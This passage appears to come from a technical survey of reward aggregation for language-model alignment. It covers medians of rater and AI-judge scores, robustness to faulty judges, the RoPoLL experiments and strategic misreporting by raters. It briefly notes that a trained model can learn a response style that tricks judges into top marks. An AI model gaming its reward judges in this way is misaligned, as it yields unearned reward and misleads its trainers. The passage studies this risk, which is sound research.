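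Fixed weights also rule out some compromises. Suppose a model can produce responses with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). For any non-negative weights that add up to one, at least one of the extremes has a weighted score of 5 or more and beats the compromise, which scores 4. A median weight vector has the same limitation. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) responds to this problem by adjusting the reward during training. One of its methods gives extra reward when the model reaches a trade-off that no earlier version matched. On maths problems with weights favouring accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and responses became shorter, but with equal weights accuracy fell slightly.

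Other methods keep the gradients separate. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the difference in size between two gradients that agree. When two gradients conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, or only the opposing part of the less important one. In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, it averaged 5.59 and 6.90, compared with 5.17 and 6.46 for the best competing method on each. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also corrects conflicting gradients but limits the correction according to the user's weights. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) accounts for how quickly each objective is converging.

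Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model that takes the desired weights in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful, so they don't have to choose one compromise during training. They train it most on the weights for which it currently performs worst. This takes about a tenth of the computing time of training a separate model for each set of weights. A provider would still have to choose default weights, and a median of users' preferred weights would be a natural candidate.

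Some objectives should not be treated as equals. Li and colleagues consider a hard reward, such as correctness, and an easy one, such as brevity. They prove that, in a simplified model, any rule that gives equal credit for earning either reward alone drives training towards the easy one. A median across objectives has a similar weakness. If correctness, brevity and format each score 0 or 1, a short, well-formatted answer has a median of 1 whether or not it is correct, so solving the problem earns no extra reward.

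Their alternative gives credit for the secondary reward only when the response earns the primary one. To identify the primary reward, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least. One 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with a brevity reward solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% when trained on the sum of the rewards. The method suits objectives with a clear order of importance, but it doesn't address how to combine ratings from people with equal claims.

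### Checks before training on a median

A trainer can test whether the choice of units affects the reward by doubling the scale of one axis, recomputing the median and converting it back to the original units. If many pairs of responses change order, the trainer should justify the scale or use a median that does not depend on it.

The number of raters also needs to be well above the number of dimensions for the depth guarantee to be useful. Raters who share errors provide less information than the same number of independent raters, so a panel of five closely related AI judges may be too small even in two dimensions.

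A median's depth can be much better or worse than the general guarantee. To test one direction, the trainer draws a flat boundary through the median and counts the raters on each side. The smaller count is an upper limit on the depth, so testing a few well-chosen directions can show that a median is poor but not that it is good. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi suggest replacing the exact search with standard classifiers such as logistic regression, which run quickly in many dimensions and find good directions to test. In the earlier example with five raters at (−10, 0), five at (10, 0) and one at (0, −6), a horizontal line through the geometric median leaves a single rater below it, so its depth is only 1/11.

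Finally, the trainer can remove each rater in turn and recompute the result. With four raters at the corners of a square from (0, 0) to (6, 6), the geometric median is (3, 3). Without the rater at (6, 6), it drops to (1.27, 1.27), and the sum of the two scores falls from 6 to 2.54. This drop may not matter if it affects every response equally, because GRPO compares responses with each other. The share of response pairs that change order when a rater is removed is therefore a more useful measure.

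## When some raters are faulty

Removing one rater and recomputing the median tests for only one faulty rater. Several raters can fail at once, and their reports may be anything from a row of zeros to numbers far off the scale. How far these reports can move a median depends on how many raters fail, where the sound raters' reports lie and which median the trainer uses.

### Contamination and breakdown

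Statisticians describe faulty raters with a *contamination* model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. In the version that Acharya and colleagues apply to AI judges, each report comes from the mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ.

The judge is competent with probability 1 − α, and its report is then the true score vector plus a random error that averages zero. With probability α, its report comes from Q, which can be any distribution. Q might describe a parser that records zeros, a judge that gives everything top marks, or a score of 600 entered on a scale that ends at 6. Nobody can see which reports came from Q. The rate α must be below one half, because a faulty majority could imitate a competent panel centred on the wrong score.

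The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move the result arbitrarily far. A single rater can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n for n raters. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of 1/2, because the middle value on each attribute stays between the lowest and highest sound scores as long as sound raters are in the majority. The geometric median also has a breakdown point of 1/2. If it moved very far away, the sound raters would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and a faulty minority could not balance them. Both medians therefore withstand one faulty rater out of three or four, and two out of five.

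A high breakdown point means that a limited number of faulty raters cannot move the result arbitrarily far, but they can still move it a long way. Suppose 51 raters put their ideal point at 0 and 50 put theirs at 10. The median is 0. If one rater from the first group mistakenly reports 10, the median jumps to 10, while the mean moves only from 4.95 to 5.05. Medians resist a few extreme reports well, but a few errors can change them greatly when the sound raters are almost evenly split. Medians therefore protect best against faulty raters when the question has a correct answer and the sound raters cluster around it.

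### How much the Tukey median withstands

The Tukey median has a lower breakdown point, and its value depends on how the sound raters are arranged. Suppose the sound raters are symmetric about a centre and faulty raters make up a share ε of the panel. Every closed halfspace containing the centre holds at least half of the sound raters, so the centre has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2. A point far outside the sound raters lies in some halfspace that contains none of them, so its depth is at most ε. The far point can be the Tukey median only if ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2, which means ε ≥ 1/3.

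Donoho and Gasko showed in 1992 that a third of the raters is also enough to break down the median, by putting all the faulty raters at one distant point. Liu, Luo and Zuo (2016), in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, obtained the same limit of 1/3 for symmetric populations without assuming that the sampled points avoid special alignments.

When the sound raters are not symmetric, they may have no point of depth 1/2. The centerpoint theorem still applies to the whole panel, faulty raters included, so the Tukey median has a depth of at least 1/(d + 1). It therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from the sound raters while ε is below 1/(d + 1). Donoho and Gasko proved that no better guarantee holds in general. In two or more dimensions, the breakdown point lies between 1/(d + 1) and 1/3. With five attributes, the lower bound is 1/6.

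These figures assume that faulty raters are added to a sound panel. In a panel of fixed size, each rater that fails also removes a good score. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) studied this stronger kind of corruption in *When does the Tukey Median work?*. Replacing a share ε of the raters can lower the centre's depth to 1/2 − ε, so in three or more dimensions a distant point can become the median once ε reaches 1/4. In the plane, the centerpoint theorem protects the median up to 1/3.

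Their example has four raters at the corners of a flat square in three-dimensional space. The centre of the square has a depth of 1/2. Lifting one rater out of the plane turns the square into a tetrahedron, in which every point has a depth of 1/4 and is a Tukey median, however high that rater goes. Zhu and colleagues also describe a method that finds the symmetric distribution that best matches the data. It has a breakdown point of 1/2 for symmetric populations, but it needs a limit on the sound raters' spread in advance and is not affine equivariant.

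Acharya and colleagues say the Tukey median has a breakdown point of 1/2 in any dimension, but Donoho and Gasko's results contradict this in every dimension above one. The median is even less robust when a panel has more attributes than judges, because breaking ties by taking the centroid then gives the ordinary mean, which one faulty judge can move without limit.

| Rule | Breakdown point for a large panel | Faults that can break a panel of three judges scoring five attributes |
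|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | One |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | Two |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | Two |
| Tukey median | From 1/(d + 1) to 1/3 in two or more dimensions; 1/4 for symmetric raters in three or more dimensions if faults replace sound scores | One, with the centroid as tie-break |

### Errors when few raters are faulty

A rule that breaks down at a smaller share of faulty raters can still be more accurate when few raters are faulty. Suppose 10% of a very large panel is faulty, and the sound raters' scores are normally distributed around the truth, with a standard deviation of 1 on each of d independent attributes. The faulty raters shift the coordinate-wise median most by all giving extreme scores in the same direction on every attribute. This moves each coordinate by 0.14, so the median ends up 0.14 × √d from the truth, or 1.4 with 100 attributes.

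The coordinate-wise median misses this error because it looks along only the d axes. Along the diagonal, the resulting point is far from the middle, with only about 8% of the sound raters beyond it. The Tukey median has to be central in every direction, including that one. A point at distance t from the truth has a depth of at most (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(t)) + ε, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The truth itself has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2. Comparing the two shows that the Tukey median satisfies

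Φ(t) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1, this gives t ≤ 0.28 in any number of dimensions. The geometric median lies between the other two when there are many attributes, as the table shows for 10% contamination.

| Attributes | Coordinate-wise median, largest error | Geometric median, largest error | Tukey median, upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
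| 20 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.28 |

A smaller panel adds sampling error. Suppose there are n raters and d dimensions, and a fraction ε of the raters are faulty. In *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) proved that with high probability the Tukey median's squared error is at most a constant times the larger of d/n and ε², for normal data with ε below 1/5 and enough raters per dimension. They also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the coordinate-wise median, the corresponding quantity is d times the larger of 1/n and ε². Ignoring constants, faulty raters therefore add more error than sampling does once there are more than about √(dn) of them for the Tukey median, or about √n for the coordinate-wise median. With 10,000 raters and 100 dimensions, that is about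 1,000 faulty raters for the Tukey median and 100 for the coordinate-wise median.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes throwing out distant reports and averaging the rest as arguably the simplest robust method, but notes that its error from contamination grows with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a sound rater who is off by about 1 unit on each attribute is about 10 units from the truth. Faulty raters can therefore submit reports that are all 10 units off in the same direction without standing out. If they make up 10% of the panel, they move the average by 1 unit.

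*Improved Performance Guarantees for Tukey's Median* (Minsker and Shen, 2024) covers errors that are larger in some directions than in others. The sampling error then depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If one direction has a variance of 1 and 99 others have a variance of 0.01, the effective rank is 1.99. With 10,000 raters and no faults, the sampling error is then of order 0.014, not the 0.1 that the dimension alone would suggest. When faulty reports replace sound ones from n raters in d dimensions, the paper's bounds apply if the faulty share is far below 1/√n or between about √(d/n) and 1/5. With 10,000 raters in 100 dimensions, the bounds don't cover shares between roughly 1% and 10%, where many real failure rates would fall.

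The Tukey median's advantage is greatest when there are many attributes, but nobody can compute it exactly in that case. With two to five attributes, the geometric median is at least as good.

All of these bounds also assume that sound raters' scores are spread symmetrically around the truth. Suppose the true score is 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 80% of sound raters report 4 while 20% report 2. Their average is correct, so the mean of a large panel is about 3.6, but the median is 4, and adding raters does not correct it. Skewed errors like this are likely near the ends of a scale, where there is little room for error in one direction.

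### A limit on the geometric median's error

For the geometric median there is a limit that requires no assumption about the shape of anyone's errors. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved that if at least a share 1 − α of the points lie within distance r of some point z, and α is below 1/2, then the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

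of z. Here z can be the true score and r the radius of the cluster of sound judges. The other points can be anywhere.

The proof uses the balance of pulls. Let m be the geometric median and D its distance from z, and suppose D is greater than r. Seen from m, the whole cluster fits inside a cone around the direction of z, and the sine of the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is r/D. Each sound judge therefore pulls m towards z with a force of at least √(1 − r²/D²). Each faulty judge can pull the other way with a force of at most 1. For the pulls to balance,

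(1 − α)√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ α.

Solving for D gives the limit.

| Share outside the cluster (α) | Largest error, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 |
| 1/3 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.34 |
| 0.45 | 1.74 |
| 0.49 | 3.61 |

The factor stays close to 1 until nearly half the judges are faulty. With three judges, one of them faulty, the error is at most 1.15 times the larger of the two sound judges' errors. If both sound judges are within 0.5 points of the truth, the result is within 0.58 points of it, whatever the third judge reports.

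The radius r does not shrink as the panel grows, because each rater is still as imprecise as before. With a large crowd, a trainer can reduce r by dividing the raters into groups, averaging within each group and taking the geometric median of the averages, as Minsker proposes. If 1,000 raters form 20 groups of 50, the random error of each group's average is about a seventh of one rater's error. But one faulty rater can spoil a whole group's average, so ten of them, or 1% of the crowd, can spoil half the averages.

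Minsker also compares this method with taking the coordinate-wise median of the group averages. His bound for the coordinate-wise version is better below about 165 dimensions at 90% confidence, or about 15,800 at 99%, even though the bound for this method does not grow with dimension.

### What the geometric median guarantees a panel of AI judges

Acharya and colleagues build on Minsker's result by first bounding how far from the truth most competent judges will fall, then applying his factor. For N independent judges, their limit holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where β is a margin smaller than 1/2 − α. With 100 judges, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, this guaranteed probability is 99%. With three judges, the number used in their experiments, it cannot exceed 31% even when α is zero, so the theorem is informative only for larger panels.

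A direct count is more useful for a small panel. If each of three judges fails independently with probability α, the chance that at least two fail on the same response is 3α² − 2α³. At α = 0.1, this is 2.8%. In the other 97.2% of cases, the limit of 1.15r applies.

Acharya and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an average error below a constant times σ(√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)), where σ measures a competent judge's imprecision. They say their upper limit on the geometric median's error matches the first term, but that limit is proportional to σ√d and does not fall as N rises, so it does not show that the geometric median improves with more judges. Their simulations support the second term better. With five attributes, σ = 0.3 and 30% of judges reporting scores 10 points too high on every attribute, the geometric median's error settled near σα√d/(1 − α), or about 0.29, as the panel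 grew.

### The RoPoLL experiments

In June 2026, Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median, which they call RoPoLL in this role, on the outputs of 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback has 1,000 responses that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
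- HelpSteer 3 has pairs of responses with human preferences, which the researchers reduced to a single number from −4 to 4. The evaluation used 100 of these samples.

On HelpSteer 3, each judge contributes one number, so the geometric and coordinate-wise medians are both the ordinary median. Only the other two benchmarks test a multivariate method.

The researchers formed four panels of three judges, with about 21, 38, 53 and 89 billion parameters in total per panel. They replaced each judge's scores for each response with faulty ones at a chosen rate, from 0% to 50%. They measured the root-mean-square error against the reference ratings. This measure gives large errors extra weight because it squares the errors before averaging them.

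| Corruption | What replaces a judge's scores | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| Inverted | The top mark minus the true score | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| Random corners | 0 or the top mark, chosen at random for each attribute | About 1.45 against 1.18 (38-billion panel, HelpSteer 2, 30% rate) |
| Far outliers | The true score plus 10 plus a wildly variable error | About 4,951 against 9.2 (89-billion panel, HelpSteer 2, 40% rate) |

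Without added corruption, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. That increase is small enough to accept if the faults the median protects against actually occur.

Faults occurred naturally at much lower rates than most of those tested. Parsers failed on 0.6% of outputs for HelpSteer 2 and none for UltraFeedback. The higher rates mentioned earlier, 3.4% on average and 33% for the smallest judge, come from HelpSteer 3. Parser failures are also easy to detect, because the software registers an error when it cannot read an output. It can then query the judge again or leave the score out, as the researchers did in the runs without added corruption. A median is more useful against faults that produce no error, such as a judge giving top marks to everything.

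In one of the main results, the 38-billion-parameter panel of three small judges beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, by 1.18 to 1.55. The researchers had corrupted 30% of the large judge's scores as well, and there were no other judges' scores to offset the faulty ones. The comparison shows the value of having more than one judge when faults are common, but not that three small judges are better than a large one that is working normally.

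### When imprecise scores favour the mean

In a control experiment, Acharya and colleagues replaced judges' scores with the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8, then clipped the result to the scale. All three rules became more accurate as the replacement rate rose, and the mean was slightly more accurate than both medians. Averaging is the best way to combine scores with independent normal errors because it uses the size of every error, while a median discards some of that information.

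The improvement also shows that the replacement scores were more accurate than the judges' own. The control therefore shows that the geometric median has no advantage against unbiased imprecision, but not which kind of error real judges make. Acharya and colleagues conclude that biased faults are the real threat, but their evidence is mixed. On UltraFeedback, three Claude models scored consistently below the reference, by 0.5 to 0.8 on truthfulness, and several small open models scored above it by similar amounts. These biases are steady and moderate, unlike the rare and extreme faults in the experiments. If a panel contains one harsh judge, one lenient judge and one neutral judge, the mean cancels most of the bias, as the geometric median does.

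### Bounded scores

The largest drop in error, from 4,951 to 9.2, depends on scores outside the rubric's scale of 0 to 4. A valid score cannot be wrong by more than 4, so an error of 9.2 is still too large for the result to be useful. When each judge is faulty 40% of the time, at least two of the three are faulty on 35% of responses, and the geometric median breaks down on those. Clipping every score to the scale would bring the errors of both rules below 4.

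The same applies to the proof that the mean's bias is unbounded. If each judge has a failure rate αᵢ and its faulty reports average μᵢ, the bias of the mean is

(1/N) × the sum of αᵢ(μᵢ − true score).

If one judge in a panel of three fails 10% of the time, that judge's faulty reports must be 30 points from the truth to produce a bias of 1 point. When scores must lie between 0 and K, a report can be at most K√d from the truth, where d is the number of attributes. The bias is therefore at most αK√d, where α is the average failure rate. For α = 3.4%, K = 4 and five attributes, the bias is at most 0.30 in distance, or 0.14 points on each attribute.

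A median can still reduce this bias considerably. Suppose the competent judges are exactly right, the true score on an attribute is y, and faulty judges report zero. The mean is too low by αy on average. The median of three is wrong only when at least two judges fail, so its average shortfall is (3α² − 2α³)y. At a failure rate of α = 3.4%, the average shortfall is 3.4% of the true score for the mean and 0.34% for the median.

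The median compares less favourably with the mean on root-mean-square error, because the median's rare errors are large. In the same example, the mean squared error is (3α² − 2α³)y² for the median and (α + 2α²)y²/3 for the mean. The two are equal at α = 1/6, and the median is better only below that rate. At 30%, the root-mean-square errors are 0.46y for the median and 0.40y for the mean.

This helps explain why the two rules were so close under zeros and inverted scores, where all the faulty judges give the same wrong answer. Acharya and colleagues attribute the similarity to the fact that such faults leave the mean unchanged if the faulty score is at the middle of the scale. But zero is the bottom of a scale from 0 to 4, so this cannot explain the result with zeros.

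### Where the gain over the coordinate-wise median comes from

Acharya and colleagues' example of a judge that reports (0, 5) when the truth is (2.5, 2.5) does not favour the geometric median once the other judges' scores are filled in. Suppose three competent judges report (2.3, 2.4), (2.5, 2.7) and (2.7, 2.4). The coordinate-wise median of all four reports is (2.4, 2.55), which is 0.11 from the truth. The geometric median is about (2.46, 2.63), which is 0.14 from the truth. The coordinate-wise median limits the effect of the faulty report because the competent judges outnumber the faulty one on each attribute, so the report does not have to be identified as unusual.

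In the experiments, however, the coordinate-wise median did worse under random corners, and only in that test. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the truth is (2.5, 2.5), competent judges report it exactly, and each faulty judge reports a random corner of the square from (0, 0) to (5, 5). With one faulty judge out of three, both medians are right. The table shows each rule's error when two are faulty.

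| The two faulty reports | Chance | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same corner | 25% | 2.36 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| Neighbouring corners | 50% | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.06 |
| Opposite corners | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two medians differ when the faulty judges report neighbouring corners. If they report (0, 0) and (0, 5), they agree on the first attribute and outvote the competent judge there, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 2.5). The geometric median is (1.44, 2.5), because the faulty judges' pulls partly cancel.

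At a 30% failure rate, counting cases where all three judges fail, the root-mean-square distance from the truth is 0.97 for the geometric median, 1.12 for the mean and 1.23 for the coordinate-wise median. The geometric median beats the mean by 13%, similar to the 19% that Acharya and colleagues measured with five attributes. In this simplified case, the geometric median's entire lead over the coordinate-wise median comes from the 22% of responses on which two or more judges fail, where neither median has any guarantee. Real competent judges disagree with each other, so some of the measured difference may also come from responses on which only one judge fails.

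The gain therefore depends on faulty judges making different mistakes. If they make the same mistake, the two medians are equally wrong. Judges that share a base model or a parser are more likely to fail in the same way, so the random-corner test probably favors the geometric median more than many real failures would.

### How many judges to use

Acharya and colleagues found that accuracy improved sharply between one judge and three, but that a fourth added little, which they attribute to correlation between the judges' scores. Four judges can also withstand only one fault, the same as three, which is another reason not to stop at four. A fifth judge would add protection, but they did not test one. The table gives the chance that too many judges fail on a response, if they fail independently.

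| Judges | Faults withstood | 3.4% failure rate | 10% failure rate | 30% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.34% | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.66% | 5.2% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 16.3% |

At low failure rates, moving from three judges to five makes unprotected responses much rarer. At a 30% failure rate it helps little, and the money is probably better spent finding out why the judges fail so often than adding two more.

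A failure rate measured before training may also underestimate the rate during training. If an unusual style of response makes two of three judges award top marks, the language model can learn to produce that style more often. The experiments used fixed sets of responses, so they could not show this effect. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on a real alignment task with naturally occurring failures. Until such a test exists, a trainer who uses a panel median as a reward should keep measuring how often the judges fail as the model changes.

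## When raters misreport to steer the result

Faulty raters can report anything, and the limits on their influence hold only while they are a minority. Strategic raters misreport only when doing so brings the result closer to the outcome they want, and any number of raters may be strategic. A median that withstands faults in almost half of its inputs can still give every rater a reason to misreport.

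In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues expect activists, companies and politicians to misreport their preferences wherever an algorithm decides which posts to remove or promote. Annotators in ordinary RLHF can also have a reason to misreport, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, because the way RLHF fits rewards resembles a Borda count. Under that rule, a response earns a point for each response ranked below it, so a rater can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

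Under a *strategyproof* rule, no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report, so raters don't need to guess what the others will say.

### Honest reports on a line

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, adapt a test from earlier work by Barberà and Peleg. If everyone else's reports are fixed, each rater can bring about some set of outcomes by changing their own. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets the rater their favourite outcome in that set.

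The ordinary median passes the test. In the earlier example, three raters want answers of 100, 200 and 900 words. If the first two report honestly, the third can only set the median between 100 and 200 words. The third rater likes 200 best of these lengths, and gets it by honestly reporting 900. Under the mean, the same rater could report 2,400 and get exactly 900.

Hervé Moulin established this property of medians in 1980. It requires only single-peaked preferences, and it also holds for groups who coordinate their reports. To raise the median, someone at or below it would have to report a higher value, and that person would be worse off as a result.

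With an even number of raters, the usual rule of taking the midpoint of the two middle reports can reward misreporting. If two raters want 0 and 1, the midpoint is 0.5, but the first rater can move it to 0 by reporting −1. Moulin solves this by adding fixed "phantom" votes before taking the median. With a phantom vote at 0.5, the result stays at 0.5 whether the first rater reports 0 or −1. Phantom votes can also build in a policy while keeping the rule strategyproof. If three raters choose a level of caution and a developer adds two phantom votes at the most cautious end, the median of the five is always the choice of the most cautious rater.

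### When the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof

The coordinate-wise median holds a separate one-dimensional vote on each attribute. Honesty remains the best report, for an odd number of raters, under two conditions:

- Each rater's preferences are separable, so what they want on one attribute does not depend on the others.
- The possible outcomes form a box, so every combination of values within the range of each attribute is available.

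Raters who judge results by straight-line distance from their ideal points have separable preferences, because squared distance is a sum with one term for each axis. If raters A, B and C have ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), and none of them can get a closer result by misreporting alone. But B and C can do so together. If both report (3, 3), the result becomes (3, 3), which is 4.24 from each of their ideal points instead of 6. In two dimensions, the coordinate-wise median therefore lacks the ordinary median's protection against groups that misreport together.

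When preferences are not separable, a single rater can gain by misreporting. Suppose the attributes are an answer's level of detail and its number of warnings, and two raters report (0, 0) and (2, 6). A third rater's ideal is (6, 6), a detailed answer with many warnings, but this rater dislikes short answers full of warnings. If the third rater reports honestly, the coordinatewise median is (2, 6), a short answer with many warnings. If the rater reports (6, 2), the median is (2, 2), a short answer with few warnings, which the rater prefers.

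If the possible outcomes do not form a box, the separate medians may combine into an impossible outcome. For example, if three raters each want to spend an entire budget on a different project, the medians are (0, 0, 0), which spends nothing. Any correction makes the amount for one project depend on what raters said about the others, which can create new opportunities to misreport.

No other rule avoids these problems in general. Zhou proved in 1991 that if raters may have any convex preferences in two or more dimensions, every strategyproof rule either confines its outcomes to a line or is a dictatorship, which always follows the same rater. Nehring and Puppe note that this result also holds for the quadratic preferences in their model.

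More rules can be strategyproof if every rater judges results only by their straight-line distance from the rater's ideal point. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 1984 theorem by Kim and Roush which implies that, in the plane, the only continuous strategyproof rules that treat raters equally are coordinate-wise medians, possibly with phantom votes. This rules out the geometric median and any continuous way of choosing a Tukey median. Coordinate-wise medians are strategyproof for these preferences with any pair of perpendicular axes, but the designer has to fix the axes before seeing the reports, because the choice of axes can change the result.

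### How much a lie gains under the geometric median

The geometric median of the ideal points of A, B and C is about (1.27, 1.27), which is 4.90 from C's ideal point. If C reports (0.9, 6) instead of the true (0, 6), the distance falls to 4.83, a gain of 1.4%. C can gain more if B's ideal point is far away, at (600, 0). Reporting (0, 9) then reduces C's distance from about 3.5 to 3.0.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure manipulability by dividing a rater's distance from the honest outcome by their distance from the best outcome they could get by lying. In the second example, this ratio is about 1.15. They prove that the ratio can be arbitrarily large, depending on how the raters are arranged. The worst cases occur when the other raters' points lie almost on a line.

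In a large population, one rater can move the geometric median only within a small region around g, the point the others would choose. The region depends on how the raters are spread. As the median moves from g to z, the others resist with an average pull of about H(z − g), where the matrix H describes how sharply the average distance to the raters curves in each direction. One rater pulls with at most one unit of force, so with V other raters the reachable region is approximately the ellipse |H(z − g)| ≤ 1/V.

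Suppose the rater's ideal point t is outside this ellipse and an honest report produces the outcome h on its edge. The pulls balance at h, so H(h − g) points from h towards t. It follows that the edge of the ellipse at h is perpendicular to H(t − h). The whole ellipse lies behind the flat boundary that touches it there, so no lie can bring the outcome closer to t than that boundary. Writing w for t − h, the ratio of the two distances is |w||Hw|/(wᵀHw). The largest proportional gain is therefore

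SKEW(H) = maximum over w of |w||Hw|/(wᵀHw) − 1.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this limit holds with high probability when there are enough raters, provided the reports cover at least five attributes and are independent draws from a smooth distribution. They also show that SKEW(H) lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1, where Λ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. By the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about matrices like H, SKEW(H) equals the lower value in any number of dimensions, so the limit is much tighter than the upper value suggests.

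| Ratio of curvatures (Λ) | Largest ratio of honest distance to best distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 5.05 |

A high ratio may still mean a tiny change in the outcome. If one rater can move the median only within a region 0.01 units across, a rater whose ideal point is 5 units away can bring the median at most 0.2% closer. Only raters whose ideal points are already very close to the median can reduce that distance by a large proportion. In large populations, the danger comes mainly from coordinated groups, which one person with several accounts can form alone.

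El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated such a group by drawing 500,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and adding 5,000 strategic voters who shared one ideal point. The gain they found grew as they stretched the distribution but stayed below 20%, even when the spread along one axis was about 40 times the spread along the other. For that shape, the formula allows a gain of about 26%. They searched only a grid of lies near the ideal point, so better lies may exist.

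The most effective lie tilts a rater's pull towards the attribute on which the others are most divided, because they resist least there. If every rater does this, the reports spread out even more on that attribute, and the incentive to lie grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that every other attribute could then stop affecting the result.

They propose a *skewed geometric median* to counter this. It uses the same technique as the affine-equivariant version described earlier, but with a linear transformation chosen to weaken pulls along the divisive attributes and strengthen the others. Suppose a rater measures distance as |S(x − t)|, where the matrix S gives some attributes more importance. The limit on the gain then becomes SKEW(S⁻¹HS⁻¹), with H now computed for the skewed median. The incentive disappears for large populations when H is proportional to S². (The paper gives the condition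 as H = S^(1/2), but its own formula and example require S².)

Finding a suitable transformation is difficult because H depends on the transformation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether one always exists and how to compute it. A single transformation also cannot remove every rater's incentive to misreport when raters weigh the attributes differently. If the trainer estimates the transformation from the reports, raters may be able to manipulate the estimate.

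### How far raters can move the Tukey median

Nehring and Puppe limit how unpopular the Tukey median can become when raters lie. One false report changes the number of raters in any halfspace by at most one. Suppose 1,000 raters' ideal points are symmetric about a centre, so its depth is at least 500, and ten raters lie. The centre's reported depth is still at least 490, and the winning point's reported depth must be at least as high. The winning point's true depth is then at least 480, so at most 52% of the raters can prefer any one alternative to it. In general, k false reports can lower the depth of the outcome by at most 2k.

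Raters who misreport can move the Tukey median further when the deepest points are more spread out. In a large normal population, a coalition of 1% of the raters can move it by at most about 0.05 standard deviations. The guarantee gives no protection for A, B and C, because the greatest depth is one rater and a single lie could lower the depth of the chosen point by two. If the centroid is used to break ties, any one of them can obtain any outcome, as under the mean, unless the scale limits the reports.

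In a 2023 version of their paper, Nehring and Puppe argue that some manipulation is harmless. Suppose a fourth rater, D, has the ideal point (6, 6). If D reports this honestly, the Tukey median is (3, 3). But if D cares much more about helpfulness than harmlessness, D gains by reporting (5, 1), which becomes the only Tukey median. Every point in the triangle formed by A, B and C was already a Tukey median for those three. They think an evaluator has no reason to object, because D's report helps choose between outcomes that were equally good for the others.

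C might well object, since the outcome is now 7.1 units from C's ideal point instead of 4.2. The argument depends on the evaluator knowing nothing that distinguishes the tied outcomes. The other three raters can also misreport, and Nehring and Puppe acknowledge that the result is then hard to predict.

### Strategic answers in RLHF

Annotators usually compare responses instead of reporting a point. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each rater has a weight vector that determines their honest answers to a fixed set of comparisons, but they can answer as if they had a different one. The raters care about what the trained model does, and the trainer wants to maximise their average reward.

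Their basic example has two raters, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two responses, with features a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (3/4, 0). There are enough comparisons to estimate the weights exactly.

| | First rater's reported weights | Sum of reported weights | Response with the higher total | First rater's true reward | Second rater's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
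| Strategic | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | b | 3/4 | 0 |

The first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, which cancels the other rater's vote for it. This raises the first rater's reward by half and lowers the average reward from 0.5 to 0.375. A similar lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

One lie can also destroy almost all of the value. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on a feature that only response a has. An eleventh rater cares slightly about a second feature, which only response b has. Response b also has a large amount of a third feature, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater claims to put a weight of 1 on this third feature, which outweighs the ten honest raters and makes b win. Rescaling every weight vector to the same length would defeat this lie, but not the one in the table, where b would still have the higher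 total.

### The cost of demanding honesty

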